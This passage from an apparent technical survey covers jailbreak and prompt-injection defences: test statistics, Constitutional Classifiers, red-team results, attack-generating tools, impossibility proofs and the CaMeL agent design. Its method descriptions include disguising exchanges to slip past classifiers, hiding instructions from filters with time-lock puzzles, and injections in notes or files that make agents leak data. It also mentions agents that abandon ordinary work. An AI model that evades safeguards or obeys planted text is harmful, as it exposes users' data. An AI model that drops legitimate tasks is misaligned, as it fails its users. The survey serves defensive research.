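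The team sent the last prompt from each session to all three defences to compare them on the same attacks. Only 14.5 percent of these prompts triggered every defence, and each defence caught some that the other two missed. That supports combining them, but the 14.5 percent alone is weak evidence that they complement each other unusually well, because three independent defences that each caught slightly more than half the attacks would produce about the same figure.

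Blocking an input whenever any one defence flags it may turn away too many honest users. Pfister and colleagues therefore searched all the ways of combining the three defences' verdicts. The best combination depended on how much weight the operator gave to security, but it often fell between blocking on any flag and blocking only when all three agreed.

### What a clean test can prove

An operator who needs a rate of 99.99 percent also needs evidence that the detector reaches it. If the true miss rate is *q*, the detector catches all of *n* independent test attacks with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no misses can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any miss rate for which that probability is below 5 percent:

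(1 − *q*)ⁿ < 0.05, which means roughly *q* > 3/*n*

No misses in 300 trials puts the miss rate below about 1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of trials as 299. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. If the detector misses one attack, the last figure rises to about 47,000.

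The trials have to be independent, and prompts from an attack generator usually are not. The 8,233 generated jailbreaks in BELLS-O provided about as much evidence as 155 independent ones, so catching them all would show only that a detector's miss rate on such prompts was below about 2 percent.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose a detector misses one in a million of the attacks that some generator produces. A random sample of 30,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including a missed attack, so the detector will probably pass the test. An attacker who finds such an attack can send it every time, and the detection rate against that attacker is then zero.

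Some researchers try to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to cause a failure, by extrapolating from the ten test queries most likely to cause one. Because the forecast uses so few queries, it depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the test.

A capable red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, can provide stronger evidence per trial than a fixed benchmark. In one of Kaur's examples, a team would break an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time, so a failed attack is nine times as likely against a safe system as against an unsafe one. To provide equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful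 result. But if the team would break both kinds of system 90 percent of the time, its failure is no evidence of which kind it attacked. The value of a failed attack therefore depends on evidence that the same team succeeds against weaker systems.

### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could connect a detection rate to the amount of harm that will follow, which the rate alone does not indicate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm.

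Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. A red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how many each member has got answered after each hour or day of work. The developer tells members when they would have been banned instead of banning them, because constant bans would slow the search for jailbreaks. It then adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to evade the identity checks.

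The developer combines these times with estimates of how attackers behave:

yearly risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making each stage take longer. If a person makes *Q* requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then:

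*p* with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p* without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days

Suppose 50 novices try each year. Without safeguards, each needs 100 requests to reach a 10 percent chance of success, which takes 20 days at five requests a day. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. If all 50 would persist for 20 days but only ten would persist for 80, and those who give up never succeed, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from five a year to one. The developer then subtracts the successes that would have happened without any AI assistant and compares the remaining risk with its limit.

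A new universal jailbreak could suddenly make this estimate obsolete. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. The simulation used example values, and the argument fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

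The team calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows precisely how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist. The estimate excludes well-funded groups and is valid only if the red team is at least as skilled as the attackers it represents. Even so, the method requires the developer to state these assumptions, so critics can challenge each one.

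### How harm, attackers and bans change the required rate

A simpler calculation can give a target for a detector. Suppose a service bans an account after *k* flagged attempts. An attacker with one account fails only if the detector catches the first *k* attempts, so with independent attempts the chance of success is 1 − *d*ᵏ. If every missed attack works and each attacker stops after one success:

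expected yearly loss = number of attackers × harm per success × (1 − *d*ᵏ)

These are the rates needed to keep the expected loss to $10,000 a year:

| Harm per success | Attackers a year | Flags before a ban | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,000 | 10 | none |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.999% |
| $100,000 | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 10 | 1 | 99% |

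The railway whose chatbot writes an unwanted birthday poem fits the first row and hardly needs a detector. A company whose agent can make large payments may need a detection rate that no detector has reached and few tests are large enough to confirm.

Bans can stop an attack that the detector would miss, because most attackers fail several times before they succeed. Pfister and colleagues estimated that ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75 percent of the Gandalf attacks that none of the three defences caught. The players did not face this rule, so they had no reason to be more careful or to start new sessions.

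Bans protect much less against attackers who can open new accounts. With a 99 percent detection rate and a ban after three flags, someone with one account has a 3 percent chance of success, while someone with 33 accounts has 99 attempts and a 63 percent chance. Strict bans can also shut out honest users. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, a person who sends 300 messages can expect three flags. Whoever wrote an indirect injection may have no account to ban, so the operator would have to block the sender or website that supplied the text.

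## How far can better detectors go?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to build a detector that can withstand determined attackers. They screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the latest published test, people spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refused only one in 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic. The short list of forbidden topics makes such results possible, and they don't carry over to detecting prompt injections or jailbreaks on every topic. Even narrow detectors have not stopped the best testers, and by December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

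### Training a classifier from written rules

The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what users may and may not get help with. For example, the chemical-weapons version permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted topics are essential because without them a classifier may learn to flag anything that mentions chemistry.

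Anthropic then uses a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse to write requests for each item on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software translates these texts, paraphrases them and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model writes further attacks from descriptions of published methods, and contractors supply ordinary harmless prompts. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for examples from real attackers.

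The team used this data to fine-tune two language models. One classifies the user's prompt. The other scores the answer after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. At each token *t*, training compares this prediction with the label for the whole answer:

*p*(*t*) = (1 − ω) × *s*(*t*) + ω × max { *s*(1), …, *s*(*t*) }

Here *s*(*t*) is the classifier's score at token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training starts with each token's own score, which keeps the process stable, and shifts to the highest score so far, because one high score is enough to stop an answer when the classifier is deployed.

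### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which meant a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody managed this in an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard, but none contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

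Many of the highest-scoring reports got their scores by exploiting the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to match parts of its checklist. Their scores probably overstate how useful those answers were. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. The team then trained smaller classifiers on chemical weapons alone, with many more examples of permitted content. In an automated test, the new system blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. It needed 23.7 percent more computing power. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample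 of 5,000, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

The automated test used kinds of disguise the team had left out of the training data, but the attacks were still fixed in advance. The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds using its own jailbreak attempts, which may have improved the result.

Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which accompanies the paper, describes a public challenge in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people then succeeded, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

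The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the system. But the challenge lasted only a week, and a real attacker could keep trying for months.

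### Screening the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining failures to using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. In some harmful exchanges, the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read separately. They therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads it together with the answer as the model writes the answer. The old input classifier could do this without any special training.

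Disguising an exchange to get past the classifiers can make the model's answers worse. In tests on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one method of disguise and to 49 percent with another. An attacker who evades the classifiers this way may therefore receive poor advice, but the gap between the two methods suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

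The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it that screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent to the larger one. Frequent false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's own activations replaces the small classifier. The simple probe described earlier averages over all the tokens in a text, but this one has to give a running score while the model is still writing. During training, it averages the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. If *z*(*t*) is that average, the error at token *t* counts towards the total with the weight:

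*w*(*t*) = exp( *z*(*t*) ) / Σ exp( *z*(*u*) )

The sum runs over all positions *u* in the text. A harmful answer often has a harmless opening, but the label "harmful" applies to the whole text, so equal weights would train the probe to flag the opening too. With these weights, a low score on the opening incurs almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless text incurs a large one.

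The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This combination let through fewer attacks than the probe or the classifier alone. It also did better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's.

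The next table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
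| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final design needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, partly because the team used newer models and more efficient software. The evidence that it stops more attacks is weaker. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The three newer designs together allowed eight in about a million attempts, less than half the old rate, so some improvement is likely. But the team changed the questions and the prizes between tests, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

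Refusals have fallen well below the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, but most of that drop seems to have come before the new designs, since a retrained version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. The final design refused 0.05 percent, and some of those requests may have been real attacks, so its false-positive rate could be lower.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. By the reasoning used earlier for clean tests, we can be 95 percent confident that the discovery rate is no higher than about one per 580 hours. An equally skilled person working full-time could still find one in 14 or 15 weeks on average, and a more skilled person might be much faster. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak in the version with two ordinary classifiers, but outside experts did, with substantial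 effort.

### Why a short list of forbidden topics helps

Few people ask an assistant about making weapons, so a classifier for that topic can be strict without refusing many ordinary requests. Covering more topics leads to more mistaken refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 percent, well above the 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone. Even the narrow version refused noticeably more of the harmless questions about chemistry, so its mistakes mostly affect people who work in the field.

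A developer could run many narrow classifiers, but their false alarms would add up. If ten classifiers each refused a different 0.05 percent of traffic, together they would refuse 0.5 percent. This approach would also work poorly on topics such as computer intrusion, where a legitimate tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing.

Making a weapon also takes many steps, so a single missed answer usually does little harm. In Sharma and colleagues' first test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone has a 60 percent chance of getting such an answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is:

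0.6¹⁰ = 0.006, or 0.6 percent

The team concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks because such a jailbreak makes attempts to get different answers succeed together. The calculation is not reassuring when a single answer or action is enough to do harm, such as when an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger.

A prompt injection can be about any topic. An instruction to forward an email is legitimate if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page. A classifier therefore has to determine who wrote the instruction and what the user has authorised, and a constitution about dangerous subjects does not help with that.

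In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of UK AISI reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This comparison supports the value of narrow protection. The developer had presumably put more work into the biological safeguards, so the difference reflects priorities as well as the difficulty of each topic.

### Do universal jailbreaks still exist?

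Testers still find universal jailbreaks in leading models, but finding them in the best-protected models takes more work than it used to. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies says the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, probably referring to the same comparison.

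Davies attributes the improvement to the engineering work some companies have put into safeguards. More capable models are not automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. Across the models Davies discusses, capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097).

Most recently, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer-intrusion requests in every round of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 up to its launch in July 2026, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised the model's system card. The institute developed some of them within hours.

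For that work, UK AISI had extensive inside access that most attackers lack. OpenAI says that, in a project on biological safeguards, it let the institute's testers use unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some protections removed, turn individual safeguards off, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. This access helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do, but the hours they need don't show how long an outsider would take.

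The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. GPT-5.6 passed in the same month that OpenAI disclosed UK AISI's successful attacks on it. The two results are compatible if a universal jailbreak exists but is hard to find without inside access.

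In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The time needed to find a jailbreak is a poor indicator of how many people could use it afterwards, since an expert can share the method with unskilled people.

### Training on more attacks

Training a defence on a fixed collection of successful attacks often gives disappointing results, as earlier tests against adaptive attackers showed. Before they turned to classifiers, Sharma and colleagues trained the model itself on such attacks, and found that the training did not reliably carry over to new situations, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

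Training on a larger collection of attacks can even protect a model less than training on a smaller one. He and colleagues compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two automated tools that generate prompt injections. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The team trained a separate copy of the model on each collection by trial and error, then tested both with three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on. The most effective of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 percent of tasks and the other copy in 27.5 percent.

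The team repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct actions. The team also built its own attack tool, which is part of the PIPETTE system. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack after training on each collection.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
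|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trial and error | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The test had only 40 tasks. The largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three gaps were one or two tasks each. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team had chosen tasks where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected Qwen model. The absolute hijacking rates are therefore higher than they would be on typical tasks.

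He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept reusing a few tricks. Rewarding a tool for each success does little to push it towards new methods once it has one that works. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so rephrasing the same trick can satisfy them. Training on thousands of such attacks may fix one weakness and leave others open.

To test this, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then used the descriptions to build a catalogue of each tool's distinct strategies. It scored how well each catalogue explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after an early peak.

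PIPETTE's tool earns an extra reward for using a new strategy:

extra reward = *S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is how well strategies already in the catalogue explain the attack. A successful copy of an old attack therefore gets almost no extra reward. The catalogue keeps earlier strategies, so the tool gains nothing by returning to them later. The tool's scores on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

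PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and training on it gave the best defence in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of size, however, because the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks.

These experiments trained agents to resist injections rather than training detectors to catch them. Sharma and colleagues offer more direct evidence about detectors. Their classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were trained on more kinds of disguise, had more training data, or were larger.

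Training can also make an agent less useful. Imitation training with RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama agent completed from 40.2 to 15.5 percent. An agent that stops work whenever a document looks odd will resist many injections, so it would score well on a test that counts only successful attacks. PIPETTE's full training method avoided this loss by also scoring individual words in the agent's output, so that training could discourage obeying the injection without discouraging the rest of the task.

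### Generating attacks during training

All three tools in that comparison attacked the original model throughout, so none of them looked for weaknesses that remained after training. A developer can instead put the attacker inside the training loop. The attacker searches for inputs that defeat the current version of the model, the model trains on them, and the attacker searches again. In principle, the training then minimises the damage from the strongest available attack:

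minimise over θ: average over tasks of max { *L*(θ, *a*) : *a* in *A* }

Here θ is the model's weights, *L* is the loss when the model faces attack *a*, and *A* is the set of attacks the attacker can find. Training on a fixed collection instead minimises the average loss over old attacks, which may no longer matter.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red in roughly this way, so results against other attackers are more informative than the GPT-Red scores in its system cards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreak attackers that were not used in training and could adjust their approach over several messages. Astra succeeded only if every attempt within the attacker's budget failed. It did better than earlier models, which suggests that the training taught it to resist more than just GPT-Red's attacks.

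An attacker that settles on a few tricks, as PISmith apparently did, would train the model only against those tricks. The same approach should work for detectors, with the attacker rewarded for attacks that get past the classifier and still produce a harmful answer. Anthropic trained its first classifiers partly on machine-written attacks, but the model that wrote them worked from descriptions of known methods. Cunningham and colleagues list better automated attackers as future work.

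### Patching after a new attack appears

A company can also accept that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and try to fix it quickly. Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it finds a weakness. Attackers' failed attempts give the company some warning. The classifiers' training data comes from written rules, so engineers can add a new kind of attack and generate thousands of variations of it.

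How much this helps depends on speed. If each new universal jailbreak works until the company patches it, and only one is in use at a time:

share of time exposed = (days to notice + days to fix) / days between new jailbreaks

If attackers found a new jailbreak every 60 days, a company that took ten days to notice each one and five to fix it would be exposed a quarter of the time. Cutting the repair to one day would only reduce this to 18 percent, because most of the delay is in noticing. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly could go unnoticed for much longer. Even a slow patch may interrupt a weapons project that takes months, but it would be too late to stop a payment that an agent has already sent.

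Anthropic switched patching off for its public challenge, so the challenge doesn't measure how well patching works. Patching can also do harm. When the MTK detector was patched with examples of one missed jailbreak, it missed more attacks of other kinds. A patch therefore needs testing against old attacks as well as the new one. OpenAI does this for its models by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

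### What theory rules out

Some limits would remain however good the training became. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge a text by its meaning. Their first argument concerns programs and uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can correctly decide for every program whether it is malicious.

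Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also concerns every possible program, but a filter could still be right about nearly all the programs people actually request. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which is still useful.

Another argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a filter checks only the model's answers, permitting some texts and forbidding others. Someone could devise a code that turns a group of forbidden texts into an equally large group of permitted ones. If the model can apply the code and the user can reverse it, any of those permitted texts might carry a forbidden message. To block every forbidden message, coded or not, the filter would have to block those permitted texts too. Because such a code exists for any permitted text, Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the filter must allow everything or nothing.

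The proof assumes that the model can apply any code perfectly and that the filter does not know which code the user has. It does not cover a filter that reads the prompt and answer together, as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier does, because the prompt may reveal the code. The proof also rules out only a perfect filter, so it puts no limit on the share of real attacks that a filter could catch.

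The third argument does apply to filters that read whole conversations. A user might ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. A filter that judges each conversation separately has no grounds for blocking any of them. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and a novice usually doesn't. Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

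Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, rely on cryptography instead. Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard example is to compute:

*f*(*r*) = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

The number *n* is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but anyone else has to square a number *t* times in succession, and extra computers do not speed this up. If the model has time for *t* squarings and the filter does not, a prompt can contain an instruction that only the model can recover. The filter cannot distinguish that prompt from an ordinary one.

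According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that defeat every such filter. Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, and they acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. The theorem does not show that Claude or GPT-6 can be attacked this way, or that an attacker could find a suitable prompt for an ordinary model.

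Two further theorems cover slower, more powerful filters, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm in a text can be practically impossible to recognise. That may be true of a complicated business plan with a damaging side effect, but it is less true of instructions for making a known weapon, which experts can recognise.

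Ball and colleagues argue that a filter has to be weaker than the model, because a company that trusted an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model. This is reasonable for everyday traffic, but a company might still pay for a second large model as a filter in a few dangerous areas. Ball and colleagues also argue that contrived examples are relevant, because theoretical weaknesses in computer security have later led to real losses. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that had once seemed purely academic to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

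Both papers leave open the possibility of detecting attacks from a model's internal state. A model can follow a hidden instruction only if the instruction affects its computation, and a probe could in principle detect that effect. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety, which is an argument for methods like Anthropic's probe. But neither paper proves that a probe would succeed, and Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily guarantee its reliability.

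## Can a system stay safe when its detector misses an attack?

A system can keep many missed prompt injections from doing serious harm if its designers assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design that locks in an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. In a 2026 test on five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent without trying to recognise injections, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. Jailbreaks have no equivalent solution, because the user is the attacker and the harm comes from the answer itself.

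Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks but don't make an insecure application secure. An agent's designer has to ask what an attacker could achieve with a piece of outside text, whether or not a detector flags it. EchoLeak, for example, would have done less damage if Copilot had lacked any one of three abilities: reading strangers' emails, opening confidential files, or sending data out without approval.

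### How CaMeL handles one request

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 at Google DeepMind. It divides the work between two models, as Willison had proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the budget to Bob, whose address is in the notes of the last meeting. An attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to send the company's salary file to an outside address.

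A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program:

```
notes   = open_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
budget  = open_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Ordinary software, the interpreter, then runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the planner cannot read. A separate model, the reader, receives the notes and the question about Bob, but it has no tools and can return only an email address. The planted line cannot make the assistant send the salary file, because no step in the program opens that file.

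The planted line might still trick the reader into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To limit the damage, CaMeL attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from several others inherits all their restrictions. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

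The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. In this case, the policy might allow an email only if the recipient has permission to read the attachment. The company has restricted the budget to its staff, so the interpreter blocks the email to the outside address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows but cannot add an action that the plan does not contain. This holds even for new kinds of injection, provided the planner works only from trusted text and the interpreter has no bugs. The labels add a guarantee about where data may go, but it is only as good as its policies.

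CaMeL does not guarantee that an answer is true. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the planted text could have made the summary false without triggering any action. The reader could also return the wrong colleague's address, and the interpreter would send the budget if that colleague was allowed to read it.

CaMeL also cannot protect a user who tells the agent to obey a document. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, an attacker who changes the file can redirect the payment without adding a step to the agent's plan. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL is not meant to stop this kind of attack.

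The software that tracks the labels can also have flaws. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways CaMeL can leak secrets. The first arises because CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low.

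The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one more bit of it. An attacker could exploit these leaks only if the planner wrote a suitable program, which is unlikely because the planner does not normally see the attacker's text. The leaks therefore weaken the claim of a guarantee more than they weaken everyday security.

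### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 5.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 43.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model. More capable models generally had smaller drops, but the drop for Claude Fable 5 was 21.4 points.

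Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it read any data. An ordinary agent can open a second file if the first shows that it needs one, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. In some tasks, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off the policies on where data may go, so these losses come from the fixed plan alone. Garby and colleagues measured how much the policies further reduce task completion, running 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7 percent of runs without the policies and 37.5 percent with them. The sample is small, but a second model showed a similar drop. Looser policies would reduce completion less, but they would also let more data through.

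### Successors to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a programming language whose security properties they had proved with a computer-checked proof. Randori first practises its program on simulated data, where mistakes do no harm, and only then runs it on real data. The planner may also "endorse" a piece of outside data, which means treating it as trusted, but it has to decide this before the agent has read anything. These are the results for the model MiMo-v2.5:

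| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Harder attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 70.8% | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | 64.6% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | 54.2% | 141 of 141 |

Only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack involve a "harder" attack, one that the steps in the user's own plan could have carried out. In the other 97, the attack needed an action or a file that the plan would never include, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop it. A high overall score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent's labels and policies work well.

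Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but it also could not carry out a legitimate request of the same kind.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent collect information about job applicants from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. A coordinating agent put the summary into the second agent's instructions. An injection in the database thus became part of a request that the second agent trusted, so that agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

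Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. The team tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model. The "Multi" columns show the results.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL | Attack success, Multi | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, Multi |
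|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
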